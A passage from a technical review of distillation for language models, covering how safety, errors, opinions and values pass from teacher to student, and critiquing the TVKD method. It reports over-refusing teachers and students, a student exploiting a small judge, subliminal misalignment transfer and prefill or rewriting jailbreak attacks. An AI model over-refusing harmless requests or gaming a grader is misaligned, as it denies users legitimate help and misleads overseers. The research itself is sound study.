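Several experiments from 2026 test whether output distillation can pass on safe behaviour, which the chat benchmarks do not measure. These experiments bear on the question only indirectly, because none of their main teachers learned safety from preference pairs. They do show that the transfer of safe behaviour depends heavily on how the student copies the teacher.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to teach SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM's developers had built safety into its initial training by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages as safe text and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. Shang and colleagues then trained each resulting model for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because harmless training of this kind often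 weakens a model's safety. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from four test sets before and after the mathematics training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before (%) | After (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with standard safety training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2 with standard safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2 distilled off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
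| SmolLM2 distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Before the mathematics training, both distilled students looked as safe as the teacher. Afterwards, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than a model with no special teacher, while the on-policy student kept most of its safety. Testing the students only before the mathematics training would have missed this difference. On-policy training alone was not enough, since a student that learned on-policy from a teacher with only standard safety training rose to 15.82%.

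The off-policy student learned from the teacher's text with forward KL, while the on-policy student learned from its own text with reverse KL, so either the text source or the KL direction could explain the difference in results. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher, and the advantage disappeared when 20% or more of the later training data was harmful.

Compliance after the mathematics training was 11.6% for the Llama student with three billion parameters and 11.9% for the one with eight billion, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% after standard safety training. Both Llama students needed an extra step to align their vocabulary with the teacher's. Because the students were at least as large as the teacher, these results provide little evidence about students too small to copy their teacher.

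*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called OPSA. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. OPSA's teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives extra instructions, which encourage it to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones helpfully. The student sees only the prompt, writes an answer, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, using an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

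Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two methods that train on fixed text, drawing prompts from the same collection. SafeChain is SeqKD from a 70-billion-parameter teacher. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own earlier answers, which it wrote under a refusal instruction where the prompt was harmful and which a filter then checked for safety. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for complying with harmful requests and two for refusing harmless ones. The reasoning score averages five tests of mathematics, science and programming. Averaging over their five models, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gives:

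| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

The models trained on text from a much larger teacher did worst of all the trained models on both scores, and this training made Qwen3-8B less safe than before. Reasoning scores fell by an average of 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 points with OPSA.

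Fu and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the opening words. On harmful prompts, the safety-instructed copy differed from the original model mostly in the first ten tokens, where words such as "Sure" and "Here" commit the model to complying. Next-token training on whole answers gives those positions no extra weight. A loss based on divergence from the teacher is large where the student and teacher differ, so most of the correction goes there.

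Results on attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer fit this account, because these attacks put the model in the middle of a mistake, the situation that on-policy training is meant to cover. OPSA resisted them better than ThinkSafe in all five models, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model the attacks' success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.6%. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works.

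OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in more than whose text they use. OPSA matches whole distributions, while ThinkSafe predicts single tokens. They also use different instructions. Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's from 30 candidates by counting how many unsafe answers each one turned into safe ones. That choice had a large effect, and in all three models they tested, instructions that converted more answers produced safer students.

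### Copying an over-cautious teacher

Safety instructions can also make a model a worse teacher. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a written set of safety principles (a "constitution") to a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text. They then distilled it into a copy without the constitution, using reverse KL on the student's text. In comparisons with the original model on one benchmark, the student won 64.5% of the time on safety but 25.0% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change. Its answers became short and formulaic. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model explained the methods and criticised them, while the distilled one declined to help.

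Wen and colleagues found that the constitution had already made the teacher terse and cautious. Reverse KL then penalized any output outside that narrow range. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 45.9%, but safety fell to 50.8%, almost back to its starting level.

They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning, using an evaluator's rewards instead of a teacher's probabilities. It reached nearly the same safety win rate, 63.8%, with no loss of helpfulness (50.7%). But on another benchmark, its compliance with safe requests fell from 95.0% to 51.8%, while the distilled student's stayed at 96.6%. The rewards also did not come from the teacher, so the experiment does not compare learning from a teacher's outputs with learning from the same teacher's values.

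Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a far more cautious teacher in *SafeSteer*, and it did much less harm. They made a model refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They found this vector by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The resulting teacher refused between 95% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. They then trained the unmodified model, as the student, to match this teacher by reverse KL on the student's own answers to 100 harmful prompts. The loss counted only 50 tokens associated with refusal.

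The two Llama students refused about as many harmless instructions as before (2.2% against 2.1%, and 1.2% against 1.6%). On two Qwen models, refusals nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.0% and from 1.4% to 2.7%. That amounts to only 11 to 14 more refusals out of 805, however, and the count relied on matching phrases such as "I cannot". Compliance with harmful requests fell from 2.9% to 0.9% and from 4.6% to 1.5% on the Qwen models. The Llama models improved less, and one barely changed.

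The simplest explanation is that the student never practised on harmless prompts, so it never saw the teacher's absurd refusals. OPSA avoids the problem by giving its teacher different instructions for harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, included general questions in their dataset, and their loss always conditions the teacher on the constitution. But Li, An and colleagues did not test the choice of prompts separately, and the restriction to 50 tokens may have helped as much. When they removed that restriction, scores on mathematics and programming fell in all four models, but they did not report refusals for that version.

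### Passing on mistakes

A student that copies its teacher well will also copy the teacher's errors. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error to see which methods transmit it. The task was to return a list of eight scored items, and they trained teachers to end the list after the seventh item about 20% of the time. Before distillation, the students made this mistake in at most one of 808 samples. The researchers then distilled students from four model families for 42 steps on the students' own text, using either forward or reverse KL.

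The students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points with forward KL, but by less than 0.05 with reverse KL. SeqKD, in a slightly longer run, passed on the error in full, with increases of 19 to 23 points. The two divergences differed in the same way for a repeated item and two kinds of faulty database query.

Both divergences are zero only when the student matches the teacher, error included, so the contrast must come from the speed of learning. Suppose the teacher makes the error with probability q and the student with probability p. With η for the size of a training step and logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), the student's logit(p) initially moves at these rates:

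- Forward KL: 2η(q − p)
- Reverse KL: 2η p(1 − p)(logit(q) − logit(p))

For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, forward KL gives an update of about 0.4η and reverse KL one of about 0.008η, roughly 50 times smaller. Under reverse KL, a token the student hardly ever chooses gets hardly any correction, however much the teacher favours it. To test this explanation, the researchers scaled up the reverse-KL update to match the forward-KL update at the point where the list could end early, and changed nothing else. The students then learned the error. The formulas did not predict how quickly students learned it over longer runs, because all the tokens share network weights.

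Reverse KL therefore delays an error more than it prevents it. After 210 training steps, three of eight runs with one student had picked up the error at the teacher's rate. When that student already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its samples, 42 steps were enough for the student to reach at least half the teacher's rate. Ordinary evaluation may not reveal the error, because many tests have the model always choose its most probable token. On Qwen3, an error made 20% of the time almost never appears in such tests.

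The same arithmetic could make good behaviour slower to learn. A student that almost never asks what an ambiguous question means might be slow to learn the habit from a teacher that often asks. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested only errors, so their results don't show whether this happens. Refusal may be easier to learn. Fu and colleagues point out that models already refuse some harmful requests before any safety training and only need to do so more reliably.

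Work on mathematics gives some evidence that on-policy distillation mainly strengthens existing habits. Cui and colleagues distilled 1.5-billion-parameter students from two teachers and compared them with the original student on competition problems, with many attempts at each. The distilled students succeeded far more often on a single attempt, but their advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. After extra sampling and checks by hand, the original student had solved 73 problems at least once, while the two distilled students had solved 65 and 63 of those and no others. Distillation is not strictly limited to existing habits, however. In a much longer mathematics run, Li, Jiang and colleagues saw a student adopt phrases from its teacher that it had not produced before.

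### Collapse

In the collapse described earlier, nearly every answer from Cui and colleagues' student ran into the length limit, yet the training loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run. The warning signs were instead the length of the answers, the share cut off, and repetition.

Larger teachers, with eight billion and 30 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Two changes on the student's side helped. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four competition tests from 10.2% to 13.2% with the original teacher, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. Starting from a student with some ordinary training on written solutions avoided the collapse entirely and reached an average accuracy of 16.4%. This student rarely wrote the text that the teacher misjudged.

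Value distillation can have the same problem, because it also relies on the teacher's scores, and the teacher scores unfamiliar text poorly. SeqKD avoids the problem because the student learns from text the teacher wrote.

### Traits nobody selected

A teacher's text can carry more than the behaviour a developer wants to copy. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied political and social opinions, which they call value preferences and which are unrelated to value functions. They trained pairs of eight-billion-parameter Llama teachers on survey questions so that the two teachers in each pair leaned towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of knowledge or a set of mathematics problems, none of which asked for opinions. The researchers fine-tuned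 small students on those answers and then gave the students the survey.

The students leaned the way their teachers did. The gap between students whose teachers leaned in opposite directions was positive for every type of teacher training, question set, demographic attribute and student, including students from the Qwen and OLMo families. It also appeared on survey questions the teachers never trained on. The lean was weakest in the Qwen student, and its strength depended most on how the researchers had trained the teacher.

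Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists also came to prefer owls, although nothing in the numbers refers to them. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This may be because, as the paper proves, if two networks start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any input also moves the student towards the teacher in general.

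A small student and its large teacher normally have different starting weights, which should prevent this kind of transfer. But Liu and colleagues found that teachers also influenced students from other model families, so there must be another way for influence to pass between them. Perhaps answers to real questions still carry some meaning related to opinions, while lists of numbers do not, but the experiments do not settle this. On-policy training does not obviously prevent transfer either. Li, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Askin and colleagues in which on-policy distillation with reverse KL passed on subliminal misalignment more strongly than training on fixed text did.

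In theory, training on log-ratios instead would remove any bias the teacher shares with its reference model, but not bias it acquired during preference training.

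## Obtaining a value signal from the teacher and checking it

DPO does not train a separate value function, so a developer who wants to distil a DPO teacher's values must first estimate them. Teachers trained with other methods may have a value function, if their developers kept it. The main sources of a value signal differ in the access they require and in how finely they score an answer.

| Source | Access needed | What it scores | Main weakness |
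|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from the teacher's own training | The critic's weights | Every prefix | Poor at telling which step helped |
| Log-sum-exp of the teacher's logits | Raw logits for the whole vocabulary | Every prefix | Contains an unknown shift |
| Accumulated log-ratio | The written tokens' probabilities under teacher and reference model | Every token and prefix | Less reliable on unfamiliar text |
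| Reward model or judge | The text of finished answers | Whole answers | Does not locate the mistake |
| Rollouts | A model to finish the answers and a way to score them | Any chosen prefix | Expensive and noisy |

A prefix here is a partial answer, and a rollout is a continuation that a model writes from a prefix to the end.

### Critics trained alongside the teacher

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, trains a value function, or critic, together with the language model. Lambert describes the critic as an additional copy of the model that predicts a value for each token. It can score every position of an answer in a single pass. But its estimates apply only to the current policy (the language model as trained so far), so developers must keep training the critic as the policy changes, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed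 Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

Most evidence on critic accuracy comes from mathematics, where a finished answer is either right or wrong. Researchers can estimate the true value of a prefix by having the model finish it many times and counting the correct answers. In *VinePPO* (2024), the accuracy of PPO's critic rose to only 65% during training, while the accuracy of estimates from rollouts stayed between 70% and 90%. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where the text was less like its training data.

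Larger critics do not solve the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between repeated runs. The paper also compared an ordinary critic with one that writes out an analysis before giving a score. Each critic scored several possible next steps, and the researchers checked how often it gave the highest score to the step that rollouts rated best.

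| Possible next steps | Guessing (%) | Ordinary critic (%) | Critic that reasons first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The reasoning critic is better but makes each round of training about 2.1 times as expensive as ordinary PPO.

Critics are much better at predicting whether an answer will succeed than at identifying which steps made success more likely. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked critics against 256 rollouts per prefix. Near the end of an answer, PPO's critic scored a prefix from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 78% of the time. But for the two kinds of reasoning step that made up about 90% of the total, its step-to-step changes in value had almost no correlation with those measured by rollouts. A critic that was also given other attempts at the same problem, labelled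 right or wrong, ranked 94% of pairs correctly, but its step-by-step correlation was still only about 0.2.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether a critic correctly predicted if the value rose or fell between two points in an answer. PPO's critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. A redesigned critic reached 52.7%, or 53.9% on the changes that rollouts could measure more reliably.

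These results matter for distillation because a token's advantage is the change in value it causes. PPO can tolerate a poor critic because the critic's estimate does not depend on the next token, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and its errors mostly add noise. This would not be true for a student that learned directly from the step-by-step changes in a critic's estimates. Answers to everyday requests are shorter than these mathematical solutions and might be easier to judge, but these experiments did not test them.

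Developers may not need a full-size critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates values with a small readout from the policy's own internal states. Policies trained this way had higher overall scores than policies trained with a full-size PPO critic, although PPO scored higher in some domains. Developers could fit a similar readout to a DPO teacher after its training to estimate values, but they would need finished answers with rewards.

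### Values computed from the teacher's probabilities

Like TVKD, *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) treats a language model as a Q-function whose log-sum-exp is V. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and argues that pre-training alone builds a reward for logical consistency into the logits. In all three cases, the teacher's behaviour still does not determine the overall level of its logits.

The formula needs raw logits, but some software returns log-probabilities instead. Because probabilities add up to one, the log-sum-exp of log-probabilities is zero at every state, a fact that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses in a proof. Applying the formula to log-probabilities would therefore give every partial answer the same value.

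The accumulated log-ratio avoids the unknown shift, but its accuracy depends on how well the reward implicit in a DPO teacher generalises. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but in five settings where test data differed from training data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

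*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks for the cause in how the two models compute a reward. A developer might accept a modest loss of 3% in exchange for a score on every token. But the loss could be larger on a small student's writing, which can differ a lot from the answers in the teacher's preference data.

Log-ratios from other kinds of model need a different formula. In *OPPO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a mathematical solution will succeed. For each token, they compare the probability a model gives it with and without the correct answer in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio of a token's probability in successful solutions to its probability in failed ones adds to the log-odds of success, not to the value itself. If the probability of success starts at 50%, a token twice as likely in successful solutions as in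 failed ones raises it to 67%, and a second such token raises it to 80%.

This method takes one extra pass per answer and no critic or rollouts, but it relies on two approximations. It uses the prediction with the hint to approximate successful solutions and the ordinary prediction to approximate failed ones. The second approximation is close when failure is likely but poor when success is likely, because the ordinary prediction then mostly reflects successful solutions. The errors also build up over long answers. Even so, the method scored up to 6.0 points higher on one competition test than the methods it was compared with, so a rough value signal can still be useful.

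### Teachers with a different tokenizer

Token-level scores are hard to transfer when teacher and student split text differently. If the teacher splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" while the student splits it into "Canb" and "erra", the teacher has no score for either of the student's tokens. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by finding the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models, which in this case is the whole word. A stretch's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so scores can be transferred between the models at that level.

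CTPD then uses two versions of the teacher, one trained with DPO and one trained the same way with the preferences reversed. The log-ratio between them sets the weight of each stretch of text in the student's DPO loss. In a preferred answer, this weight can range from about 0.6 to 4.5. CTPD also replaces the student's usual reference model with the teacher as it was before preference training.

The researchers tested two pairs of models, with Qwen teachers and Llama students. The scores are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

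| Training | 14B teacher, 8B student | 7B teacher, 1B student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.54 | 41.35 |
| Best of three output-distillation methods | 64.58 | 41.40 |
| DPO | 65.64 | 41.68 |
| DPO with token weights | 66.16 | 42.60 |
| CTPD | 67.42 | 43.26 |

CTPD did best with both students, but these tests do not measure whether people would prefer the answers. About half of the small student's advantage over DPO came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

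The advantage also cannot come from the teacher's weights alone. When Nguyen and colleagues kept those weights but used the student as the reference model, the eight-billion-parameter student scored 65.27, slightly below ordinary DPO. DPO keeps a model close to its reference, so using the teacher as the reference pulls the student towards the teacher's outputs. CTPD therefore combines value distillation with output distillation.

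### Reward models and judges

A reward model or a judge (a language model prompted or trained to grade answers) needs only text, so the models' tokenizers need not match, and the judge can be a commercial model. However, the student then learns the judge's preferences, which may differ from the teacher's.

Judges are also less suited to scoring partial answers. A strong judge can often recognise a good answer, but the value of a partial answer also depends on which model will finish it. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict how often an eight-billion-parameter model would succeed from a given partial solution. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included that model's size and average success rate, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic.

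Using a large judge throughout training is expensive, so developers often distil it into a small reward model. The simplest method has the judge choose the better answer in each pair and trains the small model on those choices. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues get more information from the judge:

1. The judge rewrites the rejected answer with as few changes as possible to make it good. If the answer uses `L[0]` for the last element of a list in Python, the judge changes it to `L[-1]`. The small model then cannot tell the two answers apart by length or style.
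2. The judge scores both versions, and the small model learns to match the difference between the scores.
3. The small model also keeps practising next-token prediction on the judge's own answers, so that it does not lose its general command of language.

With 10,000 instructions and GPT-4o as the judge, a three-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 79.5% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 70.3% for simple distillation. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the figures were 80.2% and 71.8%. The gap was much larger with GPT-4o and only 1,000 instructions. The reward model scored 76.1%, while simple distillation scored 50.3%, no better than guessing.

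The new method did less well on the hard pairs in another benchmark, RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more impressive style. It raised accuracy from 13.6% to 32.2% with GPT-4o as the judge and from 19.8% to 34.6% with Qwen3-14B, so the small models still chose the wrong answer about two times in three. The judges themselves scored only 48.2% and 52.1%.

Better reward models produced better students. Zhou and colleagues used the reward models distilled from GPT-4o to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with three reinforcement learning algorithms and two sets of prompts. In all six comparisons, the new reward model led to a higher AlpacaEval win rate, but the gain was only 1.9 to 2.7 points, compared with nine points on RewardBench.

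A student can also learn to exploit a small judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a judge of the same size that had learned from Claude Opus 4.1's grading. When the judge had learned only from numerical scores, the stories began to get worse by Opus's standards within 200 training steps, and this happened again after each update of the judge. A judge that had learned from the same amount of grading, but with Opus's full written feedback, was much more robust. Scores alone therefore seem to be a poor way to pass on a teacher's standards, at least for a task as subjective as fiction.

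### Rollouts and their cost

The average reward over rollouts from a prefix is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value for the model that generates them, whether that is the teacher or the student. The other sources of a value signal are harder to switch from one model to the other.

The estimates are noisy, especially when success and failure are equally likely. With a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points for eight rollouts and 3 points for 256. The difference between two prefixes has a standard error of 25 points with eight rollouts each, so eight rollouts can reveal a disastrous step but not a slightly unhelpful one.

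Suppose a dataset has 7,000 preference pairs and each answer is 300 tokens long. Scoring all 14,000 answers once means processing 4.2 million tokens. Computing the accumulated log-ratio requires running each answer through two models, which doubles the total to 8.4 million tokens.

Suppose the developer instead takes ten prefixes from each answer and runs eight rollouts from each prefix, averaging 150 tokens per rollout. That makes 1.12 million rollouts and 168 million generated tokens, 40 times as many tokens as in the single scoring pass. Generating a token also usually takes longer than scoring one, because a model must generate tokens one after another but can score a whole answer at once. A reward model must then score the 1.12 million completed answers, which contain about 336 million tokens.

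For most developers, rollouts are more practical as a check on a less compute-intensive value signal than as the source of the signal. Running 256 rollouts from each of 200 prefixes generates about 7.7 million tokens.

### Checks before training

A basic check is whether the signal scores the preferred answer higher in pairs not used for training. Random guessing would get 50%. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so 53% would be weak evidence that the signal works and 65% strong evidence. In some pairs, the worse answer should be longer or more polished, because the reward models of Zhou and colleagues did well on average but failed on such pairs.

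The signal must also work on the student's own text. To check this, the developer can sample several of the student's answers to each prompt, have people or a trusted judge grade them, and compare the grades with the signal. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for log-ratios. It sums them over each answer and calculates the correlation between the sums and a verified reward among answers to the same prompt. The correlation can be negative, and following the teacher's signal would then make the student worse on that prompt.

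*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes a token score based on likelihood that failed this check on a mathematics competition. The score was little better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers, and every version of training that used it did worse than training on the final outcome alone. On a biology task, the score separated the answers better, and training succeeded.

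A developer should repeat the check during training, because the student's text changes. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between their small judges and the expert fell as training went on, and that the expert's scores sometimes fell even while the correlation was positive. They needed about 1,000 graded answers to measure the correlation cleanly.

Rollouts from partial answers can test the signal. The comparison should cover changes between successive prefixes as well as overall values, because the critics that Liang and colleagues tested did far better on overall values than on changes. Teacher rollouts test whether the signal captures the teacher's value, and student rollouts test whether that value helps predict what the student can achieve. Values from log-ratios include the KL penalty, so they should not be expected to match rollout values exactly, but the two should rank most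 prefixes in the same order.

The last check is to add a constant to all the logits at each prefix, using a different constant for each prefix, and recompute the signal, which should not change. The log-ratio passes, but the log-sum-exp fails because it rises by exactly the constant added, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves.

The log-sum-exp always fails, but how much the unknown shift distorts it depends on the teacher. One way to check a particular teacher is to calculate the log-sum-exp for its reference model on the same prefixes. If the two rise and fall in the same places, most of the variation was there before preference training and is weak evidence about the preferences.

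## Training on the teacher's state values

TVKD, which Kwon and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, adds the teacher's state values to the student's DPO training. It computes those values from the log-sum-exp of the teacher's logits, which contains an unknown shift at every prefix. Most of the shifts are harmless because they cancel, but nearly all of the teacher's values cancel with them, so the student receives only one number per preference pair from those values.

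### How TVKD works

The developer needs a DPO-trained teacher, a smaller student that can already follow instructions, and a set of preference pairs. The procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher reads both answers in a pair, and the developer computes its value at every prefix s from its logits Q(s, a): V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β).
2. Each token a gets a shaping term, which is the change in value that it causes: ψ(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the text after adding a.
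3. The developer multiplies the shaping terms by a strength α and adds them to the reward implied by the preference data.
4. The student trains on the DPO loss for this new reward.

The loss for one pair is

L_TVKD = −log σ( Σ_t [β log π_θ(y_w,t | s_t) − α ψ_w,t] − Σ_t [β log π_θ(y_l,t | s_t) − α ψ_l,t] )

The formula subtracts the shaping terms because the student's log-probabilities now stand for the total reward, and the remainder is the part that has to explain the annotators' choices. Kwon and colleagues leave the reference model out of the formula for simplicity, but their appendix gives a version that includes it.

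Kwon and colleagues thought a KL term could conflict with the annotators' preferences. They preferred shaping terms because a theorem from reinforcement learning seems to guarantee that these terms leave the best policy unchanged.

They also hoped for detailed feedback. In one answer about photosynthesis, the teacher's value rose most at the words "sunlight", "chlorophyll" and "capture", which are central to the explanation.

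### One number per pair

The shaping terms of an answer add up to something much simpler. Each prefix value appears once with a plus sign, when a token leads to that prefix, and once with a minus sign, when the next token leaves it. Everything between the start and the end cancels:

ψ_1 + ψ_2 + … + ψ_T = V(x, y) − V(x)

Here V(x, y) is the teacher's value after the whole answer y. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so V(x) cancels too. Writing m for the student's margin, β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x), the loss becomes

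L_TVKD = −log σ( m − α [V(x, y_w) − V(x, y_l)] )

The teacher therefore contributes one constant offset to each pair. The jump in value at "chlorophyll" has no effect on the student, and replacing every value inside the two answers with random numbers would not change the loss. The unknown shifts inside the answers also cancel, but the shifts at the two end points remain, and nothing in the loss separates them from real differences in quality.

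The offset does not depend on the student, so it changes the weight of a DPO update but not its direction. The weight is βσ(α[V(x, y_w) − V(x, y_l)] − m).

Suppose α is 0.7, which worked best for Kwon and colleagues, and the teacher's end values for the two answers differ by 1.5, a number made up for illustration. The offset is then 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 if the teacher gives the preferred answer the higher value, and −1.05 if it gives the rejected answer the higher value.

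| Student's margin m | Weight without a teacher | Teacher agrees with the label | Teacher disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

At a margin of zero, the student learns almost three times as fast from a pair when the teacher agrees with the annotators as when it disagrees. The ratio grows during training towards a limit of about eight. This could protect the student from mislabelled pairs if the teacher's judgements are accurate, but if they are poor, the student will learn too slowly from correct labels that the teacher disagrees with.

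The cancellation has practical benefits. The teacher supplies only one number for each finished answer, so the two models can split text into tokens differently, and the developer needs to store 14,000 numbers for 7,000 preference pairs. The student also doesn't generate any text during training. Kwon and colleagues report that a training run took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards.

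### The same loss with other scores

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) had already proposed this loss, which subtracts an offset from the DPO margin so that the student separates a pair further when one answer is much better than the other. In the paper's main experiments, the offset was the logarithm of the difference between the two answers' scores. When the student still equals its reference model, a score difference of d gives the pair a weight of d/(1 + d). On a seven-point scale, a one-point lead leaves the weight at 0.50 and a six-point lead raises it to 0.86.

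The scores came from people or from classifiers built for the task. In one experiment, a 2.7-billion-parameter model learned to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while DPO with an offset almost halved it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced it nearly as much as the offset version. The gain was smaller in summarisation, where the offsets came from human ratings. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures, the offset version's summaries won 48% to 62% of the time.

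These results support using an offset, especially when data are scarce, but they depend on good scores. Amini and colleagues used the same scores to decide which answer was preferred, so the scores always agreed with the labels. In TVKD the score is the teacher's log-sum-exp at the end of the answer, which is an odd measure of quality. The DPO loss includes the probability of every token up to and including the end marker, but no token follows that marker, so DPO does not directly train the logits at that point.

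A developer who wants a teacher score for the whole answer could use the accumulated log-ratio instead. Kwon and colleagues did not compare TVKD with offsets based on log-ratios, a reward model or human ratings.

### Whether the best policy stays the same

Reward shaping adds rewards during a task to help a learner that would otherwise get feedback only at the end. It can easily go wrong. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for approaching its goal may learn to step back and forth to keep collecting the bonus.

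Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and the extra reward for a move is the new state's potential minus the old state's. A robot that moves in a circle therefore gains no extra reward overall. Ng et al. proved that such rewards preserve the optimal policy, and that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the task.

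TVKD's shaping terms have this form, with αV as the potential, so Kwon and colleagues conclude that the teacher cannot change which policy is best. But the theorem needs a condition at the end of the task, as Grześ explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With no discounting, the extra rewards in an episode add up to the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. Of these two states, the learner can affect only the last, so that state's potential works like an ordinary reward for ending there.

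Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The learner should choose the first ending, but with shaping and no discounting, the second looks better by 890. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. Removing the extra reward for the last move would not, because the states just before the end could also have misleading potentials.

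In text generation, every finished answer is a different final state. The text never returns to an earlier state, so the loops that potentials were meant to prevent cannot happen. Shaping could change the best policy only at the end of the answer.

If the teacher's value in TVKD is zero for every finished answer, the theorem applies, but the offset is zero for every pair and the student learns nothing from the teacher. If those values differ, the teacher influences the student, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

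Suppose that annotators prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and that there are enough labels to learn this exactly. With a reference model, the DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 1. An offset of 1.05 raises the best margin to 2.05, as if annotators preferred the answer 89% of the time. An offset of −1.05 lowers it to −0.05, so the student slightly favours the answer that most annotators rejected. In general, the student learns the annotators' reward plus α times the teacher's end value.

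Kwon and colleagues' proof includes the potential of the last state but treats it as independent of the actions. In text generation, however, the last state depends on the actions because it consists of the prompt followed by all of them. When deriving the loss, they set the ideal student's value function, not the teacher's, to zero at the end of an answer. Rafailov and colleagues state their version of the theorem for language models only for the case where final states have a value of zero.

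The method could still work without the guarantee. Kwon and colleagues also describe the teacher's values as soft labels, which tell the student how strongly to prefer an answer. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so they don't provide exact preference rates like the one in the 73% example. A single label looks like unanimous agreement, which makes the best margin for that pair, taken alone, infinite with or without an offset. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit and grow without limit. In practice, developers stop after a few passes over the data, and by then the weight on each pair has determined which pairs moved the student most. A teacher that gives more weight to the right pairs could therefore help, even if its offsets would be harmful with unlimited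 data.

This is the best argument for TVKD, but it depends on the end values being informative. Soft labels from a teacher do not always help. Fisch and colleagues' method trains the student to match a separate source of rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested a version that matched the teacher's reward margin, and it scored below plain DPO on MT-Bench with both of their datasets.

### Results with small students

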